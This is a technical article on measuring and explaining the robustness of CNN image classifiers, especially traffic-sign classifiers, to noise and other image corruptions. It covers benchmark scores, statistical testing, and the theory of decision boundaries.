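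Next, the tester fixes the severity levels, which should start with barely visible changes and stop before the object becomes unrecognisable. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues point out in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) that strong alterations can make the correct answer unclear even to people. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C for this reason. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a paper on networks that adjust themselves during use, follows earlier work in reporting only level 5.

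Testing at a single corruption level can't show where performance starts to decline, and even five levels may be too few. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that leaving parts of the range untested can bias the robustness estimate. With continuous coverage, the robustness gap between networks and people was larger than earlier tests had suggested, especially for blur.

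The tester then corrupts held-out images, which the network did not see in training. For GTSRB, that means holding out whole tracks. The clean and corrupted copies should form what the ISO draft calls a minimal pair, differing only in the property under test, so both need the same resizing, normalisation and file format. The tester also records the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its noise, so that others can reproduce the images. Ceccarelli and Secci published the altered images themselves, along with their software.

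The same trained network then classifies both copies, without retraining or adjustment in between. The network should be the version that will run in the vehicle. Developers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it onto a small chip, and the ISO draft warns that such changes can affect robustness.

Finally, the tester reports the error at every level. Suppose one network has errors of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12% at five increasing noise levels, and another has 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30%. Both average 10%, but the second makes fewer errors at the first four levels and far more at the strongest.

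### ImageNet-C and its scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They chose 15 corruptions: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption varies between images, so that each has its own fog cloud, for example. None of the 15 corruptions removes colour, so a good overall score on ImageNet-C is not evidence that a network can cope without colour.

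Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at level $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the levels. ResNet-50, a deeper network, has a corruption error of 80% for this noise, so it misclassifies about 71% of the images. A network with an mCE below 100% makes fewer errors than AlexNet on average, but it can still misclassify most of the images.

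Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference network would do, but the choice affects the scores. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses a WideResNet as the reference for CIFAR-10-C, a version with small images, so its mCE values are not comparable with those based on AlexNet. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions, without a reference network. The mCE is still used, though often alongside newer test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports it for ImageNet-C and for two later collections, one with 10 new corruptions and one with 12 that take the three-dimensional scene into account.

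A network can achieve a low mCE just by being more accurate in general. To isolate the effect of the corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images from both sides of the ratio:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The two scores can rank models differently. ResNet-50 has a better mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% against 84.7%) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%).

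The relative score is unstable for mild corruptions because it is divided by the rise in AlexNet's error, which is small in those cases. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points. It raises the error of SqueezeNet, a compact network, by about 40 points, which gives SqueezeNet a relative corruption error of 229%. Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110% instead of 118%.

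For very small disturbances, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set, ImageNet-P. Each of its sequences contains more than 30 versions of one image. In the noise sequences, the first frame is clean and each later frame is the same image with a little fresh noise. The flip probability is the share of noisy frames on which the network's answer differs from its answer on the clean frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames,

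$$FP = \frac{K}{m\,(n-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of noisy frames on which the answer changed. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability, which is 23.65% for Gaussian noise, gives the flip rate. In sequences with gradual changes, such as a slow rotation, the calculation compares each frame with the one before it.

The flip rate measures only how consistent a network's answers are, so a network that called every image a stop sign would have a perfect flip rate of zero. A tester can compute it without knowing the correct answers, even on unlabelled video from a car. It can also rank networks differently from the mCE. VGG-19, an older network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better average flip rate, 66.9% against 72.8%.

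### Scores for a sign classifier

The simplest alternative is the accuracy drop, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on corrupted ones. The ISO draft describes a pass criterion that requires this drop to stay below a threshold. A classifier that performs poorly on clean images can meet this criterion because it has little accuracy to lose.

Per-class error shows failures that barely change overall accuracy. If one type of sign makes up 2% of the test images and the network misclassifies all of them after colour removal, overall accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points, even though the network can no longer recognise that type of sign.

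Calibration describes whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Among answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. A common measure sorts the $n$ answers into groups $B_k$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{confidence}(B_k)\bigr|$$

If a network is 95% confident on a group of noisy images but correct on only 70% of them, its calibration gap is 25 points. A driving system that ignores only low-confidence answers would let these errors through. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) reports both calibration and accuracy for traffic signs in simulated snow and rain. It uses CURE-TSR, a dataset with 14 types of sign and 12 types of disturbance, including noise, with five levels of each disturbance.

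None of these scores distinguishes between harmless and dangerous mistakes. Reading a 70 km/h limit as 80 is less serious than reading a 30 as an 80. To account for this, a tester can assign a cost $C$ to every confusion and average it over the images, where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$:

$$\text{average harm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The following invented example compares two models. The reference model has an error of 10% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones. An ordinary error counts as 1 and a dangerous confusion counts as 20.

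| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 2% | 8% | A |
| Error on corrupted images | 20% | 22% | A |
| Corruption error | 50% | 55% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 14 points | B |
| Relative corruption error | 60% | 47% | B |
| Dangerous confusions per 1,000 corrupted images | 30 | 10 | B |
| Average harm per corrupted image | 0.77 | 0.41 | B |

Model A makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images. Model B has the smaller accuracy drop only because it does worse on clean images, which is a poor reason to prefer it. Its lower average harm is a better reason, but that depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Here, model B has lower average harm whenever a dangerous confusion counts as more than twice as harmful as an ordinary error. Anyone using such a score should therefore set the weights before seeing the results.

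### How certain is the result?

A test uses a limited sample of images, and another sample would have given a slightly different error. If the images are independent, the standard error of an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an error of 8% on 10,000 images, the 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{10{,}000}} \approx \pm 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

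Images from a moving car are rarely independent. If a network misreads a dirty sign in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. For sequences of $m$ images in which the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With sequences of 30 images and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 15.5. The 10,000 images carry about as much information as 645 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±2.1 points. The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images in tracks of 30, so it shows 421 physical signs. At the same correlation, its effective size would be about 815 images.

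The tester doesn't have to guess the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, gives a formula that estimates its effect from the results themselves. For large samples, it amounts to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{t}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(e_{t,i}-\bar{e})\Bigr)^2}$$

For a sign classifier, $t$ is a track, $e_{t,i}$ is 1 if the network misclassifies image $i$ of that track and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{e}$ is the overall error. The inner sum adds the differences between a track's results and the overall error. If errors often occur together within tracks, these differences cancel less and the standard error grows. If all images of a track had the same result, each track would count as a single observation. Independent noise in each frame may weaken the correlation within tracks, so the tester should compute the interval separately for each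 noise level.

Comparing two networks requires a different calculation, because both classify the same images and find many of the same ones difficult. McNemar's test ignores the images on which both are right or both are wrong. It uses only $b$, the number of images that the first network alone classifies correctly, and $c$, the number that the second alone classifies correctly:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

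If the networks were equally good, $b$ and $c$ would differ only by chance, and $\chi^2$ would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests. Suppose one network misclassifies 800 of 10,000 images, the other misclassifies 860, and both misclassify 700 of the same images. Then $b$ = 160, $c$ = 100 and $\chi^2$ = 13.8, which is strong evidence of a difference. The two networks' separate 95% intervals overlap, and a test that ignored the pairing would show no significant difference. A tester can also use McNemar's test to compare one network's answers on clean and corrupted copies of the same images.

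McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 10,000 images came in sequences of 30 and the differences between the networks had a correlation of 0.5 within each sequence, $\chi^2$ would shrink by a factor of 15.5 to about 0.9. The apparent difference could then easily be due to chance.

Running many comparisons also risks mistaking chance for a real difference. With 15 corruptions at five levels, a tester who compares two equally good networks 75 times should expect three or four "significant" differences at the 5% level. Ceccarelli and Secci saw a similar effect when several of their object detectors scored slightly higher on some altered images than on clean ones. One had an average precision of 87.25% with simulated dirt and 86.63% without. The researchers attributed most of these gains to small fluctuations. Among 130 scores, many from corruptions that do little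 harm, a few will probably beat the clean score by luck.

### Corruptions that measure the same weakness

The mCE gives each of the 15 corruptions equal weight, but some of them test nearly the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this overlap by training three copies of a network. The first trained partly on images with corruption $c_1$, the second partly on images with corruption $c_2$, and the third, the standard network, only on clean images. For each copy, they calculated the share $R$ of its clean accuracy that remains under each corruption. The overlap is

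$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1} - R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the copy trained on $c_1$ and $m_2$ the copy trained on $c_2$. The first fraction compares the benefit of training on the wrong corruption with the benefit of training on the right one. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under shot noise, training on shot noise raises this to 90%, and training on Gaussian noise raises it to 86%. The fraction is then 36/40 = 0.9, so Gaussian noise is almost as good a preparation as shot noise itself. An overlap of 1 means that the two corruptions are interchangeable in this sense, and 0 means that training on one gives no net help with the other.

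In ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture, also overlapped considerably. Two quite different network designs gave similar results. Laugros and colleagues then checked four networks that other researchers had made more robust. One, ANT3x3, improved on the standard ResNet-50 by 21 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 points on the remaining corruptions. The other three also improved more on the overlapping group. Three of the four did worse than the standard network both when a corruption set the pixels along the image's edge to a single random value and when a plain square covered part of the image.

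The same imbalance can arise in a test of noise and colour. Suppose a tester averages the error over four kinds of noise and one greyscale conversion. A change to the network that lowers the error by 10 points on each kind of noise and raises it by 10 points on greyscale images would lower the average error by 6 points. If the tester first averaged the four noise results and then gave noise and colour equal weight, the average would not change.

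Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. *MNIST-C* (2019) describes a similar selection for handwritten digits, which reduced 31 corruptions to 15 and avoided groups on which networks performed alike. A vehicle test, though, should include two overlapping corruptions if both faults are common, and the tester can correct the resulting imbalance by adjusting their weights.

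### Design errors

Training or tuning a network on the corruptions later used to test it is a tempting mistake, because the result then shows how well the network handles familiar disturbances instead of new ones. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 test conditions. In the final version of the paper, they discourage it and ask researchers to disclose it.

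Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four spare corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change in colour saturation. *BIRD* (2025) instead makes networks robust to the 15 standard corruptions and tests them on the spare ones. This only partly tests robustness to new corruptions, since speckle noise is much like the noises used in training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) found that several augmentation methods that had done well on ImageNet-C were markedly less effective on corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C.

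With a single seed, researchers can't tell how much of a result depends on one draw of the noise. SwordBench repeats its Gaussian and shot noise tests with five seeds. However, adding new noise to the same images doesn't replace testing on new images. To find out whether a training method works reliably, researchers also have to train the network several times from different starting weights.

A noise level can be meaningless without the pixel scale. Ceccarelli and Secci give standard deviations from 0.2 to 5 but don't state the scale. A standard deviation of 5 is faint grain if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but it leaves almost nothing of the picture if they run from 0 to 1, where even 0.2 is strong noise. Readers have to check the published code to find out which scale applies.

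Two studies with the same σ are also not comparable if one adds the noise before shrinking the images and the other adds it afterwards. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the published JPEG files of ImageNet-C are significantly harder for networks than the same corruptions applied in memory, apparently because of the compression damage. A network tested on the files would therefore look worse than an equally good one tested in memory.

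Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2018 that robustness on 32 × 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. *From Snow to Rain* resizes its traffic signs to 32 × 32 pixels, so its results may not apply to a classifier that takes larger images.

Many tests apply noise and colour loss only separately. The ISO draft requires testers to evaluate disturbances both individually, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) starts with six corruptions and tests 160 combinations of two to six, including all 30 ordered pairs, because the order in which corruptions are applied matters.

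A test of noise and greyscale conversion can be much smaller. Five noise levels and a noise-free condition, each with and without colour, require only 12 runs. If noise alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, greyscale conversion alone by 2 and both together by 12, the extra 5 points come from the combination and would not show up in separate tests.

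## Why does random noise change a network's answer?

Noise changes a network's answer only if it gives another class the highest score. Between the pixels and the scores, the noise passes through filters, rectifiers and pooling, each of which alters it differently.

### Noise in a single filter

A filter's output is a weighted sum of pixel values. If every value carries independent noise of level σ, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of

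$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \sigma\,\|w\|$$

With noise of σ = 0.1, a filter that averages a 3 × 3 block over all three colour channels (27 weights of 1/27) has output noise of about 0.02. A filter that subtracts one pixel value from its neighbour (weights of +1 and −1) has output noise of about 0.14, which is more than the noise on either pixel. Subtraction removes the brightness that the two pixels share, but their errors are independent and don't cancel.

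Edge detectors work by subtraction, so they carry noise forward. A network needs them because the outline of a sign and the digits on it are differences in brightness or colour. The effect of the noise depends on the edge. On a blurred sign whose brightness rises by 0.1 from one pixel to the next, the two-pixel filter responds with 0.1, which is less than its own noise. A wider filter could subtract the average of one 3 × 3 × 3 block from the average of the block beside it. The centres of the blocks are three pixels apart, so the response is 0.3, while the noise is only 0.027. This raises the ratio of response to noise from 0.7 to 11. However, the wider filter also blurs the small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 on a distant sign.

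In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measure how much noise a filter passes by the squared norm of its weights, ‖w‖². They prove that for smoothing filters, ‖w‖² is inversely proportional to the square of the filter's width, so doubling the width quarters ‖w‖² and halves the noise level.

The formula doesn't hold for row noise, which is the same across a whole row. At the same σ, the 27-value averaging filter leaves row noise of 0.058, three times as much as it leaves when the noise is independent in each value. A filter that subtracts horizontal neighbours removes row noise completely.

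### From random noise to a systematic shift

After a filter, most CNNs apply a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. On a plain grey surface an edge detector should output zero. With noise its output fluctuates around zero, and the rectifier keeps only the positive half. If $s$ is the noise level at the rectifier's input and $a$ the clean value there, the average output is

$$E[\max(0,\,a+\varepsilon)] = a\,\Phi(a/s) + s\,\varphi(a/s)$$

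where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area beneath it to the left of a value. For $a$ = 0 this gives about 0.4$s$, the same result as for clipping on a black pixel. The shift shrinks to 0.08$s$ when $a$ is one noise level away from zero on either side, and to less than 0.01$s$ at two. Noise therefore hardly changes the average output of units that respond strongly or are firmly off. It mainly raises the units that were near zero, which include every edge detector looking at a plain surface.

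For the two-pixel filter at σ = 0.1, $s$ is 0.14, and the plain surface produces an average response of 0.056 instead of zero. Averaging in later layers can't remove this shift. If a filter in the next layer averages 100 such units with independent noise, the random part shrinks to 0.008, but the shift stays at 0.056. The deeper layers therefore receive a nearly constant offset that was absent during training on clean images.

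The mismatch is easy to see in batch normalisation, a step in many CNNs. During training, the network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each map. In use, it subtracts that mean and divides by that standard deviation. If a map has a standard deviation of 0.10 on clean images and noise adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.14, the total is √(0.10² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.17. Dividing by the stored 0.10 then gives the later layers values spread 1.7 times as widely as those they were trained on. Re-estimating the stored values on noisy images can correct part of this.

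Max pooling adds to the upward shift. When four equal values carry independent noise, the largest is on average 1.03 noise levels above the true value. Average pooling has no such bias and halves the noise. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each kind of pooling near the input, and average pooling gave higher accuracy on noisy images in all five datasets. The gain ranged from 0.7 percentage points on birds, well within the variation between training runs, to 15.8 on aircraft. They also tried always taking the value at the same position in each block, which neither adds bias nor averages out noise. This beat max pooling on only two of the five datasets, so average pooling probably helps more by reducing noise than by avoiding bias.

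Noise in an empty part of the image can reduce accuracy as much as noise on the object. Cohen and Gilmore replaced pixels in pictures of handwritten digits with uniform noise and classified them with a small CNN. Accuracy was 74.4% when the noise covered the digit and 67.0% when it covered the same number of background pixels. Their network has no rectifiers, and the noise also brightened the black background, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shift described above.

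### The distance to another answer

A 48 × 48 colour image is a point in a space with 6,912 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. Let $m$ be the Euclidean distance from a clean image to that boundary.

If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a weighted sum of the noise values with ‖w‖ = 1, so by the filter formula its standard deviation is σ, however many pixels the image has. The chance of crossing is

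$$P = \Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

| Noise level σ | $m$ = 0.1 | $m$ = 0.2 | $m$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 11% | 0.6% | below 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 2.3% | below 0.001% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.38 | 40% | 30% | 9% |

At $m$ = 0.2, doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the risk sevenfold. Accuracy can therefore change little at low noise levels, then fall quickly once σ approaches the distance of many test images from the decision boundary.

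A distance of 0.2 from the boundary is tiny, equivalent to changing each of the image's 6,912 values by 0.6 grey levels. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the image by about 0.1 × √6,912 = 8.3, which is about 42 times as far, but it changes the answer in only 2.3% of draws because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

A sign classifier with 43 classes has many decision boundaries, and each one nearby adds to the chance that noise changes the answer. If five boundaries each lie 0.2 from the image in unrelated directions, noise with σ = 0.1 has about an 11% chance of pushing the image across at least one of them.

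### Random noise and the worst case

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares two distances. The first is $m$, the size of the adversarial perturbation, which is the smallest change of any kind that alters the answer. The second is how far an image must move in a randomly chosen direction before the answer changes. The paper proves that, for flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions, the second distance is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the first. For a 48 × 48 colour image the factor is 83, as in the earlier example of a weighted-sum score.

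Errors become common, though still far from certain, when the noise is √$d$ times as large as $m$. Noise of level σ moves an image by about σ√$d$, so noise of this size has σ = $m$. According to the formula above, it moves the image across a single flat boundary in 16% of draws.

The theorem also covers noise that is partly random and partly chosen by an attacker, who can combine $k$ random directions freely. The attacker then needs a change $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the smallest possible one. If $k$ is 1% of $d$, that is only ten times the smallest, and the change may still be invisible.

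For curved boundaries the theorem needs a condition. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/$R$, where $R$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply bent point. The condition is

$$\kappa\, m \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{k}{d}$$

Here $\zeta_2$ depends on $k$ and on how certain the result should be. It is close to 1 when $k$ is above about 250. With several classes, the condition applies to each boundary close enough to matter.

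Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured distance by the predicted one, and the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case, down to $k$ = $d$/100. These measurements don't reach purely random noise, which corresponds to $k$ = 1. For photographs from ImageNet, $d$/100 is still about 1,500 directions.

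### Where the flat approximation fails

At $k$ = 1 the guarantee is loose. With two classes and the paper's example setting for certainty, even a flat boundary is guaranteed to lie only between 0.3 and 33 times √$d \cdot m$ away, with a probability of at least 70%. Part of this spread reflects real variation, because some random directions point more directly at the boundary than others.

The curvature condition also becomes extremely strict. For $m$ = 0.2 and $d$ = 6,912, the radius $R$ would have to be at least 6,912 even if $\zeta_2$ were 1, and $\zeta_2$ is over 1,000 in the example setting. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 83, so the boundary would have to be almost perfectly flat across the range of possible images. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers and found them nearly flat except where two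 boundaries meet. For one classifier, the curvature in the slice satisfied the condition at $k$ = $d$/1,000. A network that doesn't meet the condition may still follow the √$d$ rule, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A simple case shows how much a slight bend can matter. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius $R$ and the image lies $m$ inside its surface. Noise that moves the image sideways also brings it closer to the surface, by about σ²$d$/(2$R$), so the chance of leaving the ball is roughly

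$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m - \sigma^2 d/(2R)}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $m$ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the flat formula gives a risk of 2.3%. A boundary that curves with a radius of 1,000 raises the risk to 4.9%, a radius of 173 raises it to 50%, and a radius of 100 raises it to 93%. If the boundary bends the other way, the risk falls. These figures are illustrative, because real boundaries don't bend equally in all directions. The extra term is almost the same in every draw of the noise, much like the offset from a rectifier, and it grows with the square of σ. A network that copes well with weak noise can therefore fail at a lower noise level than the flat formula predicts.

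Camera noise also breaks the assumption that values vary independently. In a 48 × 48 colour image, row noise shifts all 144 values in a row together. If a linear classifier's weights are equal within each row, row noise moves the score 12 times as far as independent noise with the same σ, which reduces the factor of 83 to about 7.

### The smallest noise that fools a sign classifier

In 2016, Habibi Aghdam, Jahani Heravi and Puig, in *Analyzing the Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks against Image Degradation*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network misclassify an image. They minimised

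$$\psi(x + r) + \lambda\|r\|$$

When the network's answer is correct, ψ is a multiple of the correct class's score. When it is wrong, ψ is the gap between the winning score and the correct class's score, so the best solutions lie just across the decision boundary. An earlier objective rewarded confident mistakes, which can require a larger change than necessary. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm that recombines the best candidates, alters them slightly and keeps the best solution found so far.

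For a network trained on 48 × 48 images from the German benchmark, the search found changes that people can barely see. The paper calls them minimum noise, but they are adversarial perturbations, because the algorithm tailors them to the network. An evolutionary search can miss the true minimum, so the decision boundary may be even closer.

The researchers then tested random Gaussian noise at 12 levels, from σ = 1 to σ = 40 on the 255 scale, with 150 noisy copies of each test image per level. The sign classifier got most images right under weak noise and began to make more mistakes at σ = 8, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula for a flat boundary, an image with a 2.3% risk of misclassification at that level lies about 0.06 from the boundary. A change of that size, spread evenly across the image, shifts each value by a fifth of a grey level, so the nearly invisible changes found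 by the search would be expected.

Habibi Aghdam and colleagues say the errors occur because a CNN is highly non-linear, so small changes in the input cause large changes in the output. Fawzi and colleagues show that non-linearity isn't necessary for such errors, because even a perfectly flat boundary between classes can lie very close to an image. Habibi Aghdam and colleagues also report errors at σ = 1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and infer that the gaps between its classes are slim. However, that network misclassified 21% of the clean images, so many of those errors may be unrelated to noise.

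### Smoother filters after adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces clean training images with versions altered to cause mistakes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares the filters of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with those of adversarially trained copies. The copies' first-layer filters looked much smoother, and their edge detectors were often black and white where the originals were colourful. Total variation measures a filter's roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring values. Averaged over the convolutional layers, total variation fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20.

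Chen and colleagues then fed clean images and copies with level 1 Gaussian noise to both versions of AlexNet. The noise made the first-layer maps rougher in the ordinary network but hardly changed their roughness in the adversarially trained one, even though that network had not been trained on random noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that smooth filters block pixel noise.

The measurement only partly supports this. The noise level in a filter's output depends only on the filter's norm, ‖w‖, so a smooth filter and a rough one with the same norm pass equally strong noise. But the smooth filter's noise varies more gradually across the map, which lowers total variation without making the noise weaker. A smooth filter still has an advantage if it responds more strongly to the image than a rough filter with the same norm, as the wide edge detector does.

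Smoother filters also did not consistently improve performance on corrupted images. On average across the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained AlexNet did better than the original, but the other two adversarially trained networks did worse than their originals. The comparison used only images that both versions of a network had classified correctly when clean. Chen and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, so the training changes much more than the filters' response to noise.

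### What in a network's design matters

Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained image models with and without Gaussian noise and compared their rankings. Many were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process each patch with a filter of the same size. Models with larger patches rose in the ranking under noise, as the filter theory predicts. But a rise in rank can overstate the robustness of a model that starts near the bottom. In one pair, the model with 32-pixel patches gained 131 more places than the one with 16-pixel patches, yet its accuracy fell almost as much (16.5 points versus 16.9), and it remained less accurate on noisy images. In another pair, the model with larger patches lost more accuracy than the one with smaller patches.

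The evidence on input size is a little stronger. One transformer scored higher on clean images at 384 × 384 pixels than at 224 × 224 (84.2% against 81.8%), but lower on noisy ones (54.9% against 60.9%). A larger transformer scored almost the same at both sizes under noise. Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on five datasets with different filter and image sizes and found that larger first-layer filters and smaller images improved accuracy under noise.

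The constants used to normalise the input also affected accuracy under noise. CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, divide pixel values by about 0.26, while many other transformers divide by 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that the smaller divisor raises an upper limit on the network's sensitivity by a factor of 1.91. When they retrained CLIP models on photographs of pets with the larger divisor, accuracy under noise rose, by 21.6 points in one case. But division scales the image and the noise equally, so their ratio at the first filter doesn't change. The gain must come from how the later layers respond to the new scale, which the upper limit doesn't explain.

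Other studies add noise inside the network instead of to the image. According to *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), noise reduces accuracy more when it enters at an earlier layer, because it spreads through all the layers that follow. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) compares two small CNNs with nearly equal accuracy on clean test data (92.3% and 92.1%). Under the same internal noise, the variances of their outputs differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the trained weights.

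In *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Rhodes University, Fiorentinos tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio inside a network reveals its sensitivity to random noise. Using nine CNNs and brain tumour scans, she compared each layer's activity in the tumour with its activity in the background. She also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's output to see how well it separated the tumour types.

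The ratio and probe accuracy often diverged. On the original scans, the ratio in ResNet-50 fell with depth while probe accuracy rose. With strong Gaussian noise, the ratio in VGG16 dropped sharply, yet probe accuracy in its last layers remained almost perfect. In EfficientNetB0, the ratio stayed fairly high in the early layers, but accuracy was poor throughout. Fiorentinos concludes that the ratio alone doesn't reliably predict accuracy. She suggests that connections that carry a layer's output past later layers may also carry noise forward, but the nine networks differ in too many ways to isolate that effect.

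The boundary calculation shows one reason why the ratio fails as a predictor: the ratio includes noise in every direction, but the answer depends only on noise that points towards another class. A probe also has an advantage over the network because it is trained to use whatever information a layer still holds. The network's later layers keep the weights they learned in training, so they can fail because of a constant offset that a newly trained probe would subtract.

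## How much accuracy do classifiers lose under noise?

Published accuracy losses range from 0.01 percentage points, for a network that reads handwritten characters, to a loss that left a traffic sign classifier no better than guessing. These differences come from the type and strength of the noise, the task, the size of the network and how its developers trained it.

### A German sign classifier under mild noise

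Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg tested a CNN on the 43 sign types of GTSRB in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021). Their network has six convolutional layers and takes 48 × 48 pixel colour images. They trained it on 8,880 images, less than a quarter of the benchmark's training data. It made 388 errors on 10,000 clean test images, an accuracy of 96.12%, which is below the 99.46% that the IDSIA committee had reached ten years earlier.

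The researchers then altered the same 10,000 images in four ways, choosing the strength at random for each image. For noise, they added Gaussian values with σ between 0.01 and 0.1, or about 3 to 26 grey levels. For contrast, they multiplied all pixel values by a factor between 1 and 3. For brightness, they added up to 0.4 to every value, and for blur they used Gaussian filters 3 to 7 pixels wide. Noise caused the most errors, 788, about twice as many as on the clean images. Brightness caused 704 errors, blur 565 and contrast 415.

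This order depends on the ranges tested. Blur might have caused more errors than noise if the noise had stopped at σ = 0.05 or the blur filters had been wider. The 27 extra errors under changed contrast could easily be chance. The 400 extra errors under noise are not broken down by noise level, but most probably came from the upper part of the range, since Habibi Aghdam and colleagues saw their sign classifier get worse from about σ = 0.03.

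### Which signs the network confuses

Agarwal and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a developer can predict the confusions from the training data. For each sign type, they collected the 43 scores that the network gave to every training image of that type. These form a cloud of points in 43 dimensions, which they described by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how the scores vary together. They measured the separation of two clouds $a$ and $b$ with the Bhattacharyya distance:

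$$d_{a,b} = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^T\,\bar{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar{\Sigma}|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a|\,|\Sigma_b|}}, \qquad \bar{\Sigma} = \frac{\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b}{2}$$

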